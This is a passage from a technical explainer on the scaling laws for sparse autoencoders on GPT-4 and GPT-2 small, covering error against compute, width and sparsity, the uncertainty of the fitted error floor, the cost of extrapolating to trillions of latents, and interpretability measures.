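With most of the latents alive, Gao and colleagues could measure how an SAE's size affects its reconstruction error, measured as normalized MSE, and they fitted three laws to the results. $L(C)$ is the lowest error reachable with training compute $C$. $L(N)$ is the error of an SAE with $N$ latents once further training no longer helps. $L(n,k)$ is also for fully trained SAEs, and gives the error as a function of both the number of latents $n$ and the number of active latents $k$.

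### Error against compute

With a fixed compute budget, one can train a narrow SAE for a long time or a wide one briefly. For $L(C)$, the team looked for the lowest error at each budget, whether or not the SAE had finished improving. The method comes from language model pretraining, and Anthropic had applied it to SAEs in April 2024, using a loss that combined reconstruction error with an L1 penalty.

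The fit for GPT-4 is

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The plotted budgets run from around a billionth to around a hundred-thousandth, and the SAEs have roughly 10,000 to 10 million latents. At a billionth, $C^{-0.084}$ is 5.7, so the law gives an error of 0.09 + 0.32 = 0.41. At a hundred-thousandth, it gives 0.24.

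With an exponent of −0.084, the reducible error falls very slowly as compute grows. Ten times as much compute removes 18 percent of it, and halving it takes about 3,800 times as much ($2^{1/0.084}$). Over that whole 10,000-fold range of budgets, the reducible error halves just over once. The smallest SAEs lie off the trend, so the power law describes somewhat less than the full range.

The compute curve, $L(C)$, depends heavily on the details of training. On GPT-4, the team had to clip gradients, which caps the size of each update, because training could otherwise diverge at high learning rates. Clipping changed $L(C)$ substantially but not $L(N)$. The team also kept a running average of each SAE's weights. Early in training, this average is worse than the latest weights, so for $L(C)$ they used whichever had the lower error.

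Gao and colleagues had a more basic objection to $L(C)$. People use a language model for its predictions, so a lower prediction loss makes the model more useful. An SAE is useful for its latents rather than its reconstructions, since anyone who trains one already has the original activations. A wider SAE can reach a lower error without having better latents, because its information bottleneck is looser. The team concluded that comparing errors across widths is unfair and that training for the best error per unit of compute is "arguably unprincipled".

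One way to measure the bottleneck is to count the bits needed to specify which latents are active, $\log_2 \binom{n}{k}$. With $k = 32$, that is about 330 bits for an SAE with 16,384 latents and 426 bits for one with 131,072. Each doubling of the width adds about 32 bits, one per active latent. So a wider SAE has more ways to describe an activation vector, even if the extra latents don't correspond to anything specific.

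The team raised this objection only against $L(C)$, but it applies to the other laws too, because they compare errors at different widths.

### Training to convergence

An SAE on the compute curve may have a high error because its dictionary is too small or because it hasn't finished training. To remove the effect of unfinished training from $L(N)$, the team trained each SAE until its error stopped falling, to within a small tolerance, then fitted the final errors against the number of latents. They describe the result as a bound on the best reconstruction their method can achieve if compute is no concern. In practice, they would stop training somewhere between the budgets for $L(C)$ and $L(N)$.

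The bound applies only to OpenAI's training method, which used the Adam optimizer with a constant learning rate. Several schedules that lowered the rate during training did not consistently reduce the number of tokens needed. OpenAI still expected that better schedules, optimizers and auxiliary losses could greatly improve the optimization. Any improvement that lowered the final errors would also move the $L(N)$ curve.

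Wider SAEs need lower learning rates. In a sweep over SAEs with 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the largest learning rate that still converged was proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of latents halves it. Going from 65,536 latents to 16 million, a factor of about 256, would reduce it by a factor of 16. The best rate was also about four times smaller for $L(N)$ than for $L(C)$, presumably because a lower rate makes slower progress at the start but ends up closer to the best solution.

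Wider SAEs also need more training. The runs in that sweep took between 0.6 billion and 7.9 billion tokens to converge, depending on the width and the learning rate. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence, $T$, grows approximately as

$$T \propto n^{0.6} \ \text{(GPT-2 small)}, \qquad T \propto n^{0.65} \ \text{(GPT-4)}$$

On GPT-4, an SAE with ten times as many latents therefore needs about 4.5 times as many tokens to converge. Each token also takes more compute, because the encoder scores every latent. If compute per token is proportional to the number of latents $n$, the compute to convergence grows as $n^{1.65}$, which is about 45 times as much for ten times as many latents.

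These exponents are rough. The number of tokens to convergence depends on the learning rate, and the team tried only a coarse set of rates, so the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4. The published exponents average over several values of $k$ and come from one layer of each model. On GPT-2 small, SAEs for earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge.

The trend can't continue forever. Each token trains only $k$ latents, so over $T$ tokens the average latent is trained on $kT/n$ tokens. If $T$ grows as $n^{0.65}$, that average shrinks as $n^{-0.35}$, so using ten times as many latents cuts it by more than half. Gao and colleagues point out that it would eventually approach zero. At some width, the number of training tokens must start growing almost in proportion to the number of latents, and full training will then take even more compute than the measured exponent implies.

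The team allowed one technical exception. An infinitely wide SAE with random initial directions already contains a latent pointing along every possible activation vector, so with their initialization it would be optimal before any training. The exponent could therefore stay very slightly below 1. They thought this effect was too slow to matter at realistic sizes.

Training an SAE for longer doesn't necessarily require more text. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov varied the number of training tokens and the number of distinct activations separately. After a short initial phase limited by the variety of activations, fresh ones added little, and replaying a stored set preserved both reconstruction and interpretability. This cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with negligible loss of quality. They tested several kinds of SAE, including TopK, on Llama-3.1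 and Qwen3 models. If GPT-4 behaves similarly, the exponent of 0.65 describes how training length grows, and the amount of distinct text needed could grow more slowly.

### The joint law for width and sparsity

A separate $L(N)$ curve for every $k$ would need its own multiplier, exponent and floor. The joint law ties them together in one formula with six coefficients. The team fitted it to GPT-4 SAEs with $k$ set to 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512, and with widths from a few thousand latents to around 100,000:

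$$L(n,k) = \exp(a + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

| Coefficient | Role in the formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Reducible error, constant term | −0.50 |
| $\beta_k$ | Reducible error, weight on $\ln k$ | 0.26 |
| $\beta_n$ | Reducible error, weight on $\ln n$ | −0.017 |
| $\gamma$ | Reducible error, weight on $\ln k \ln n$ | −0.042 |
| $\zeta$ | Floor, constant term | −1.32 |
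| $\eta$ | Floor, weight on $\ln k$ | −0.085 |

The formula is easier to read once the terms containing $\ln n$ are together. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, write it as an ordinary power law with a floor, whose parts all depend on $k$:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

With the GPT-4 coefficients, the parts are

$$A(k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}, \qquad \alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k, \qquad B(k) = 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

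The multiplier $A(k)$ is computed from $a$ and $\beta_k$, and it scales the reducible error. It equals the reducible error that the formula gives for an SAE with one latent. This value is above 1 for every $k$ in the fit, which would be worse than always predicting the mean. It has no physical meaning, though, because the smallest SAE in the data has thousands of latents.

The exponent $\alpha(k)$ comes from $\beta_n$ and $\gamma$. With $\beta_n$ alone, the exponent would be 0.017, and a thousandfold increase in width would remove only 11 percent of the reducible error. Nearly all the benefit of width comes from the interaction term $\gamma$, which adds 0.029 to the exponent each time $k$ doubles, so extra latents help more when the SAE can use more of them at once.

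A larger $k$ lowers the reducible error for all the SAEs in the fit, even though $\beta_k$ is positive, because $k$ also appears in the interaction term. For a fixed number of latents $n$, the reducible error is proportional to $k^{0.26 - 0.042 \ln n}$, and this exponent is negative for any SAE with more than about 490 latents. At 131,072 latents, doubling $k$ removes about 15 percent of the reducible error.

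The floor $B(k)$ comes from $\zeta$ and $\eta$, and falls slowly as $k$ grows. Doubling $k$ lowers it by about 6 percent.

For $k = 32$ and $n = 131{,}072$, the exponent is 0.163 and $n^{-0.163}$ is 0.147. Multiplying by $A(32) = 1.49$ gives a reducible error of 0.22. Adding the floor of 0.20 gives 0.42. The same calculation for the other values of $k$ gives:

| $k$ | Exponent $\alpha(k)$ | Floor $B(k)$ | Error at 16,384 latents | Error at 131,072 latents | Increase in width that halves the reducible error |
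|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 71 times |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 37 times |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 23 times |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 16 times |
| 512 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 12 times |

Gao and colleagues published the coefficients to two or three digits, and the rounding alone makes these errors uncertain by about 0.01.

At $k = 32$, halving the reducible error takes 71 times as many latents, an increase comparable to the entire range of widths in the data. Under the token law, this also requires about 16 times as many tokens, so compute grows roughly 1,100-fold. At $k = 512$, the same halving takes about 60 times as much compute.

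Raising $k$ lowers the error with much less compute than adding latents does. With 16,384 latents, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowers the predicted error from 0.51 to 0.43. Getting a similar reduction while keeping $k$ at 32 takes eight times as many latents and, by the token law, about 30 times as much compute. A larger $k$ adds little compute because the encoder has to score every latent anyway. The reason to keep $k$ small is the hope that sparser latents are easier to interpret, which the law doesn't measure.

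The joint law also gives a rough estimate of how much wider SAEs benefit, at the same $k$, from having more combinations of latents to choose from. An SAE with 16,384 latents needs $k = 43$ to match the 426 bits available to one with 131,072 latents and $k = 32$. Raising $k$ from 32 to 43 lowers the narrower SAE's predicted error from 0.51 to 0.49, compared with 0.42 for the wider SAE. By this measure, the extra combinations account for only about a fifth of the improvement from widening. The bit count leaves out the strengths of the active latents, but including them would favor the narrower SAE, which has more active latents. Wide dictionaries therefore seem to fit GPT-4's activations better even after accounting for the extra combinations.

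### How well the data determine the floor

The only justification for the floors in $L(C)$ and $L(N)$ is that they improve the fits. By contrast, the floor in a scaling law for language models has an obvious meaning, since text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model has some prediction loss.

Adding a floor also changes the exponent. At $k = 32$, the predicted error falls from 0.51 to 0.42 as the width grows from 16,384 to 131,072 latents. A power law without a floor through those two points has an exponent of 0.09, while the law with a floor has an exponent of 0.16. Zaher and colleagues call the first kind of exponent an "effective no-floor exponent" and warn that it underestimates how fast the reducible error shrinks. Exponents from fits with and without floors are therefore not comparable.

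Estimating a floor takes SAEs of at least three widths, because the curve for a single value of $k$ has three unknowns ($A$, $\alpha$ and $B$). With only three widths, no measurement is left to check the curve's shape. Zaher and colleagues, who worked with public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, fitted floors only at layers where at least three widths were available.

OpenAI's GPT-4 data pass that test, since the team had several widths for each of five values of $k$. But the data stop at 131,072 latents, where the reducible part still makes up about half of the predicted error (53 percent at $k = 32$ and 42 percent at $k = 512$). The floor is therefore an estimate of where the curve would level off if it kept its shape.

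The compute law gives a reason to doubt that estimate. With unlimited compute, anyone could train an SAE of any width to convergence, so for the same $k$, $L(C)$ and $L(n,k)$ should approach the same floor. Both laws were fitted to the same model's activations, but the floor of $L(C)$ is 0.09, roughly half the joint law's 0.16 to 0.20. The caption of the compute plot doesn't give $k$, but a different $k$ can't plausibly explain the gap, because the joint law reaches a floor of 0.09 only at a $k$ of about 360,000. Some disagreement is understandable, since the fits cover different ranges of width and the compute curve includes SAEs that hadn't converged, but the floor is the quantity that matters most for a complete reconstruction.

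Zaher and colleagues describe $B(k)$ as the variance that no dictionary can capture at a given sparsity. The GPT-4 data don't support a claim that strong. The law summarizes one training method's results with dictionaries of up to around 100,000 latents, and a wide enough lookup table could in principle reconstruct everything with a single active latent.

The fitting procedure is another source of uncertainty. In a survey of more than 50 papers, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) report that the choice of optimizer, loss function and starting values can all change a scaling law's coefficients considerably. They recommend confidence intervals and tests on models larger than those in the fit, and note that most of the papers they reviewed included little validation of their fits. Gao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their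 six coefficients. The predicted errors inside the measured range are probably fairly reliable, because quite different combinations of exponent and floor can give nearly the same values there, but the exponent and floor are individually less certain.

### Where the joint law breaks down

The law holds only when $k$ is small compared with $d$, the number of entries in the activation vector, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches $d$. In the toy SAE from the first section, $d$ was 3, and the six latents pointed both ways along each axis. With $k = 3$, it reconstructs every vector exactly by using one latent per axis.

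The formula can't represent this, because $d$ doesn't appear in it and $B(k)$ never reaches zero. For instance, if GPT-4's vectors had 10,000 entries, an SAE with $k = 10{,}000$ could reconstruct them perfectly, but the formula would still give a floor of 0.12.

Problems start before $k$ reaches $d$, because an SAE can lower its error by learning the $k$ directions along which the activations vary most and using them on almost every token. This is close to principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data. It works badly when $k$ is small, because a few fixed directions miss most of the variation. As $k$ grows, its error can approach that of a solution in which each latent activates rarely.

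To check for this, the team measured how often the $d$ most active latents in each SAE fired. On GPT-2 small, where $d$ is 768, SAEs with many frequently active latents started to appear at around $k = 256$ and were much more common at $k = 512$. The scaling laws broke down at about the same values of $k$. Many of the trends relating $k$ to the error bent significantly, and at $k = 512$ the error became much less sensitive to the number of latents.

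In the narrowest SAEs, the latents can hardly be sparse. With 2,048 latents and $k = 512$, the average latent is active on a quarter of all tokens. With the same width and $k = 256$, it is active on an eighth, which Gao and colleagues thought might be an intermediate case.

The joint law for GPT-4 includes the same values of $k$, but the team reported the check for frequently active latents only on GPT-2 small. Indirect evidence suggests that the GPT-4 SAEs had not reached this regime. In the GPT-4 fit, the error is most sensitive to width at $k = 512$, the opposite of the pattern on GPT-2 small. GPT-4's activation vectors are surely longer than GPT-2 small's 768 entries, so 512 active latents are a smaller share of its dimensions. Applying the law to another model would require judging $k$ relative to that model's $d$, and the published coefficients don't indicate when to stop increasing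 $k$.

### Larger subject models

The coefficients of the joint law are specific to GPT-4. To see how the curves change with the subject model's size, the team trained SAEs with $k$ fixed at 32 on the whole GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spans about six orders of magnitude.

Larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same error. Their exponents were also closer to zero, so each doubling of the number of latents removed a smaller share of the reducible error. A large model's disadvantage therefore grows as the target error falls. Gao and colleagues plot this but give no formula for how the exponent depends on model size, so outsiders can't use the result to calculate how many latents a model larger than GPT-4 would need.

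GPT-2 small fits the pattern, although it isn't part of the family. The team quotes an $L(N)$ exponent of about −0.26 for it, while the joint law gives −0.16 for GPT-4 at $k = 32$. At these exponents, halving the reducible error would take about 14 times as many latents on GPT-2 small and 71 times on GPT-4. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in architecture and the team used layers at different relative depths.

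Sengupta and colleagues take the result to mean that the number of latents must grow with the size of the language model. That is true for a fixed $k$, but a fixed $k$ may be more restrictive for larger models. If a larger model represents more features on each token, 32 active latents cover a smaller share of them, and the error rises even if the dictionary has a latent for every feature. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from a shortage of latents. Increasing $k$ with the size of the subject model might offset part of the rise in error. On GPT-4 with 131,072 latents, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowers the predicted error from 0.42 to 0.34.

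## What the fits predict beyond the sizes that were trained

OpenAI wrote in its June 2024 announcement that a full map of the concepts in a frontier language model may need "billions or trillions of features", and that this would be challenging even with its improved techniques. The announcement doesn't explain where those numbers come from. A billion latents would be about 60 times as many as in the largest GPT-4 SAE, and a trillion about 60,000 times as many. The joint law for width and sparsity predicts how well SAEs of any width should reconstruct GPT-4's activations, but its predictions for SAEs this large may be unreliable, because OpenAI fitted it to SAEs with at most 131,072 latents.

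### Predicted errors at a billion and a trillion latents

The errors in this table are calculated from the coefficients that Gao and colleagues published, and only the first row is within the range of their fit. In the second row, OpenAI's "16 million" is assumed to be $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, because the other widths in the study were powers of two.

| Latents | $k = 32$ | $k = 128$ | $k = 512$ |
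|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1 trillion | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited (the floor) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

At $k = 32$, increasing the number of latents from 16.8 million to a trillion lowers the predicted error by only 0.08. Getting within 0.01 of the floor would take about 24 trillion latents. At $k = 512$, a billion latents would be enough to get that close.

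The law predicts that an SAE with a fixed $k$ never reaches full reconstruction. With 32 active latents, at least a fifth of the variance in GPT-4's activations would stay unexplained, however wide the SAE is. OpenAI's estimate, which was about concepts, could still be right, because even an SAE with a latent for every feature can leave an error when $k$ is small. If the law is right, though, the error is a poor guide to whether the SAE has a latent for every feature, because the curve is nearly flat by a trillion latents whether or not features are still missing.

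### The missing measurement at 16 million latents

The joint fit uses SAEs with between a few thousand and 131,072 latents, a range of about one and a half orders of magnitude. The 16.8-million-latent SAE is 128 times wider than the widest of these. An SAE with a billion latents would be about 7,600 times wider, and one with a trillion would be about 7.6 million times wider, or almost seven orders of magnitude.

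A converged SAE with 16.8 million latents would have more than doubled the measured range on a logarithmic scale. Because the run stopped early, the team left it out of what they call a consistent $L(N)$ series. In an appendix, they plotted the $L(N)$ curve again with an extra point for the run's best checkpoint (the saved weights with the best result).

That point can't confirm the law. More training should have lowered the error further, so the checkpoint gives only an upper limit on the error of a converged SAE. An error above the extrapolated curve could mean that training was unfinished or that the curve flattens earlier than expected. Only an error clearly below the curve would be informative, because it would mean that the law overestimates the error at large widths.

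The run may have stopped well short of convergence. In the team's learning-rate sweep, the slowest SAE took 7.9 billion tokens to converge, presumably at the sweep's largest width of 65,536 latents, and the fastest run at that width took about 2 billion. If the number of tokens grows as $n^{0.65}$, an SAE with 16.8 million latents needs about 37 times as many as one with 65,536, or between 75 and 290 billion. The run used 40 billion. This estimate is rough because the team doesn't name the sweep's subject model. The upper end is favored because a good final error calls for a low learning rate.

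### Three curves through the same data

The floor matters more the further one extrapolates, but the data constrain it only weakly. At $k = 32$, the joint law has a floor of 0.20 and an exponent of 0.16. A power law with a floor of 0.09 and an exponent of 0.12 gives the same errors at 8,192 and 131,072 latents, and so does one with no floor and an exponent of 0.09.

| Latents | Floor of 0.20 | Floor of 0.09 | No floor |
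|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 32,768 | 0.474 | 0.476 | 0.477 |
| 131,072 | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.419 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 1 trillion | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Between 8,192 and 131,072 latents, the three curves never differ by more than 0.003, but at a trillion latents, one predicts more than twice the error of another. Telling them apart within the measured range would require very precise error measurements, but Gao and colleagues trained each SAE only until its error stopped falling to within a tolerance. At 16.8 million latents, the curves are about 0.03 apart, so a fully trained SAE of that size might have shown which curve fits best.

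The real fit used more data than this comparison, combining five values of $k$ and including narrower SAEs, where the curves separate again. Adding a floor also improved the fits, which is decent evidence that the curves bend. Zaher and colleagues describe the floor as a refinement the team added once they had enough widths to see the flattening. But a bend is compatible with many floors, and the published law gives only one.

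Rounding is a smaller problem. Varying the coefficients within their rounding ranges changes the predicted error at $k = 32$ by up to about 0.016 at 8,192 latents and 0.012 at 131,072, and by less than 0.01 at 16.8 million latents and beyond. Confidence intervals would be much more useful than extra digits, but they are commonly left out. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) reports that most methods for estimating scaling laws produce only a single best estimate. It also notes that some real scaling curves have inflection points, which the usual power-law formulas can't represent. If the SAE curve changes shape at larger widths, even an exact floor from the present data would be wrong.

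### How floors behave in other scaling laws

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in language models, where developers fit curves to small training runs to forecast the loss of large ones. Like OpenAI's formulas, theirs consist of a floor plus one or more terms that shrink as a power of size.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the same law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at four model sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near the data, but their floors differed greatly. A forecast far beyond the data is little more than an estimate of the floor, and the team concluded that such estimates aren't reliable until the curve begins to saturate. In the GPT-4 fit, the reducible part still makes up about half of the error at the widest SAEs, so the curve still has some way to fall before it saturates.

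When Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard language model architecture, the predicted winner depended on how they fitted the floor. One version puts its normalization layers before each block and the other after. With a separate floor for each, the "after" version eventually won, at sizes beyond any they had tested. With a shared floor, the "before" version stayed ahead. A similar uncertainty affects any claim about which SAE design will win at a billion latents.

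Forecasts can remain ambiguous even after careful fitting. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of language model runs and fitted each with the standard procedure, which starts an optimizer from many points and keeps the best result. They then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well, and picked those with the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest training budget. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

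Some of that spread comes from poor optimization, since the standard fits had errors between 2 and 180 percent above the lowest possible. To separate the two causes, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that divides the parameter space into boxes and discards every box that provably contains no good fit. On synthetic data, it confirmed that two fits were both within 1 percent of the best possible one, even though their estimates of the compute required differed 75-fold. For a formula with one power law and a floor, the same form as OpenAI's law at a single $k$, the good fits formed a long curved region in which the floor, multiplier and exponent change together. The three curves in the table above show the same tradeoff between floor and exponent.

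OpenAI, which has the errors of the individual GPT-4 SAEs, could run this search and report a range of floors instead of one.

*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), which translates scaling laws from one dataset to another, calls the asymptote, or floor, "a fundamentally difficult quantity to estimate". Its forecasts held up over 20-fold extrapolations, and it suggests that poor estimates of the floor may explain the failures beyond that. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the extrapolation distance, and that estimating the floor adds uncertainty tied to the multiplier and the slope. It recommends repeating runs with different random seeds and checking the curve against sizes left out of the fit. For GPT-4, the closest thing to a check against left-out sizes is the plot with the unfinished 16-million-latent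 SAE.

Leaving out the floor isn't necessarily safer. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a refit of six models from the open Pythia series in which omitting the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the squared error almost ten times larger. A curve can clearly need a floor even when the floor's value is uncertain, and this is probably true of OpenAI's fits.

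### Two laws with different floors

A mismatch between two of Gao and colleagues' fits gives reason to doubt the floor. Their compute law, $L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$, levels off at 0.09, about half the joint law's 0.16 to 0.20, although the two should have the same limit for any one value of $k$.

The paper doesn't appear to give the $k$ of the compute runs, but the published curves rule some values out. At the largest budgets in the plot, around a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the SAEs have roughly 10 million latents and the compute law gives an error of 0.24. With $k = 32$, the joint law predicts that even a converged SAE would need about 6 billion latents to reach that error. With $k = 128$, it predicts 0.24 for a converged SAE with 10 million latents, but the SAEs on the compute curve had generally not converged, so their error should be higher. Either the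 compute runs used a $k$ of more than about 128, or the joint law already predicts too high an error at 10 million latents.

If $k$ stays fixed at 512, the value most favorable to agreement between the two laws, the compute law drops below the joint law's floor of 0.16 at about a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Beyond that point, the laws together imply that SAEs with limited training beat the best that fully trained SAEs can do with the same $k$, which is impossible if both laws describe the same training method. At least one law must fail by then. At $k = 256$, the contradiction appears earlier, at about 2 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

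If $k$ varied, the laws needn't contradict each other, but the compute law is harder to interpret. Raising $k$ lowers the error without adding latents to the dictionary. If the team used a larger $k$ at larger budgets, part of the fall in error would come from the extra active latents, and 0.09 would not be the error floor for SAEs at any fixed $k$. The compute law would then be of little use for predicting what a larger dictionary can do.

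Neither floor is clearly more trustworthy. The compute plot covers a much wider range of SAE sizes, about three orders of magnitude, but its errors include the effects of unfinished training. At the largest budgets, about 60 percent of the predicted error is still reducible, so that curve is even further from its floor than the joint law's. The floor could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.20, and perhaps outside that range.

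### Why the token trend has to end

The following table estimates training compute by extending the GPT-4 trend for tokens to convergence, $n^{0.65}$. Values are relative to an SAE with 131,072 latents and the same $k$, and assume that compute per token is proportional to width.

| Latents | Tokens to convergence | Training tokens per latent | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16.8 million | 23 times | 1/5.5 | 3,000 times |
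| 1 billion | 330 times | 1/23 | 2.5 million times |
| 1 trillion | 30,000 times | 1/260 | 230 billion times |

An SAE with 16.8 million latents has 128 times as many latents as one with about 131,000 but trains on only 23 times as many tokens, so the average latent receives a training signal from 5.5 times fewer tokens. Gao and colleagues expect the trend to break because of this decline.

The team doesn't estimate where the trend breaks down, and that point might be a long way off. Assuming $k = 32$, the average latent in the sweep's 65,536-latent SAE was active on almost 4 million of the 7.9 billion training tokens. Extending the trend to a trillion latents reduces that to about 12,000, which could be enough to learn a direction. But some latents in the team's SAEs fire far less often than others, and those would run short of examples first. They may also be the ones that matter most for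 completeness, since a wider dictionary is supposed to add rarer and more specific features.

If the trend held only up to 16.8 million latents and tokens then had to grow in proportion to width, a trillion latents would need about 17 quadrillion tokens instead of 370 trillion. The supply of text might not be the obstacle if GPT-4 SAEs can reuse stored activations, as Koriagin and colleagues found for other models, but training would still require almost 50 times as much processing.

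### The cost of wider dictionaries

Even if the trend holds, lowering the error takes an enormous amount of compute. Using 2.5 million times the training compute of a 131,072-latent SAE would lower the predicted error at $k = 32$ from 0.42 to 0.25. Increasing the width another thousandfold would multiply the compute by another 90,000 and lower the predicted error to 0.22.

Stopping before convergence takes less compute. In the compute plot, roughly a thousandfold increase in latents goes with roughly a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. If that ratio continues, the best use of half a percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute would be an SAE with around a billion latents, and a trillion latents would take roughly 50 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. These figures are very rough, since they come from the marks on the plot's axes. The compute law gives a less rough estimate of the error of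 an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. Setting $C$ to 1 gives 0.09 + 0.056, or about 0.15.

Memory is another constraint. Even with activation vectors as short as GPT-2 small's, a trillion latents would need about 1.5 quadrillion weights. The encoder's scores also take up memory, and Gao and colleagues found that they already used much of it in their runs. With a billion latents, a batch of 131,072 tokens would produce 131 trillion scores.

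OpenAI suggested combining SAEs with mixture of experts as future work. This design splits a network into many experts and uses only a few of them on each input. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this by adapting the Switch layer from language models, in which a small routing network sends each input to a single expert. The SAE then scores only that expert's latents instead of the whole dictionary, which removes most of the computation that OpenAI's custom GPU routines couldn't avoid.

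In principle, an SAE with a trillion latents, split into a million experts of a million latents each, would compute only a million routing scores and a million latent scores per token, or 2 million scores instead of a trillion. But the weights would still take up as much storage, and each latent would still need enough examples to learn from.

Reducing the compute needed for training changes the error reached with a given amount of compute, but not necessarily the error reached with a given number of latents. An SAE that must take its $k$ latents from one expert is less flexible than one that can use the whole dictionary. If a common feature occurs in inputs that go to different experts, each of those experts needs its own copy, which uses up latents without adding anything new. *Switch Sparse Autoencoders* reports separate scaling laws for compute and for the number of parameters, which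 is the right way to separate these effects. Mixture of experts could make a billion-latent SAE practical to train, but its error might still follow the same curve in the number of latents, or a slightly worse one, with the same uncertain floor.

In the forum thread about Gao and colleagues' paper, the author answering questions thought that, given a trusted method for finding features, the engineering needed to capture all of a model's behavior was doable and might take another year. The author called such numbers very low confidence and "basically made up". The forecast is about whether someone can build a sufficiently large SAE, but under the fitted joint law, no width is sufficient at a fixed $k$.

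## Measurements of the trained dictionaries beyond reconstruction error

Reconstruction error doesn't show whether latents are meaningful, so Gao and colleagues also tested their SAEs in four other ways. They wrote that the results "all generally improve with autoencoder size". Most of that evidence comes from GPT-2 small.

| Test | Subject models | With more latents | With a larger $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
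| Prediction loss using reconstructed activations | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | Better | Better |
| Best single latent for a known concept | GPT-2 small, plus three GPT-4 SAEs | Better | Better, then worse |
| Explaining latents by word patterns | GPT-2 small only | Better | Worse |
| How few predictions each latent affects | GPT-2 small only | Better | Better, then worse |

The reversals come at $k = 512$, where GPT-2 small's SAEs have many latents that are active very often.

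### Prediction loss: 10 percent or 98.2 percent

The first test measures how much worse the language model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions instead of its own activations. With the 16-million-latent SAE inserted, GPT-4's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Earlier SAE work used a different score, on which the same SAE gets 98.2 percent. That score compares the SAE with replacing the activations by zeros:

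$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $H$ is the model's prediction loss under one condition. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed about the text so far, so $H_{\text{zero}}$ is very large and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original loss is 2.00 and the loss with the activations set to zero is 12.00. An SAE that gives a loss of 2.18 has recovered 9.82 of the 10 points, or 98.2 percent. But language models improve slowly with compute, so closing the remaining gap of 0.18 by training could easily take ten times as much compute. If zeroing had given a loss of 22 instead, the same SAE would have scored 99.1 percent.

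The compute comparison is the more informative of the two, but it covers only one layer and doesn't mean that the SAE found a tenth of GPT-4's features. The SAE hadn't finished training, so a converged one of the same size should do better. Gao and colleagues give the figure only for this SAE, so nobody outside OpenAI can plot it against width.

When $k$ is fixed and only the width varies, the increase in prediction loss follows a clean power law in the normalized MSE. The main plot shows this for GPT-2 small, and the GPT-4 runs were consistent with it. This is good evidence that widening an SAE recovers some information that the model uses.

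The same relationship limits how much a wider dictionary can help. Under the joint law with $k = 32$, the error falls from 0.30 at 16.8 million latents to a floor of 0.20 as the number of latents grows. If the increase in prediction loss were proportional to the error, an unlimited number of latents would remove only a third of that increase. The actual reduction depends on the power law's exponent, which Gao and colleagues don't state.

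Comparisons between different layers or token positions are less reliable. SAEs on the last two layers of GPT-2 small can have lower error than those on earlier layers but damage the predictions more. The first token of a text is by far the easiest to reconstruct, but in most layers, replacing it with its reconstruction is especially harmful. The preprint by Gao and colleagues adds that changing $k$ after training can also make the power law fail.

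The direction of the error matters as well as its size. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024), Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's activations with either SAE reconstructions or random vectors at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random vectors did. A random error probably falls mostly in directions that later layers hardly use, whereas an SAE's error seems to include things the model relies on. Leaving a fifth of the variance unexplained can therefore harm the model's predictions more than one would expect from the size of the error.

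### Looking for known concepts

The second test checks whether an SAE has latents for concepts that researchers expect a language model to represent. The team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, including the sentiment of Amazon reviews, the language of a text, a person's occupation, and phrases such as "living room". For each task they fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to each latent separately and kept the best result:

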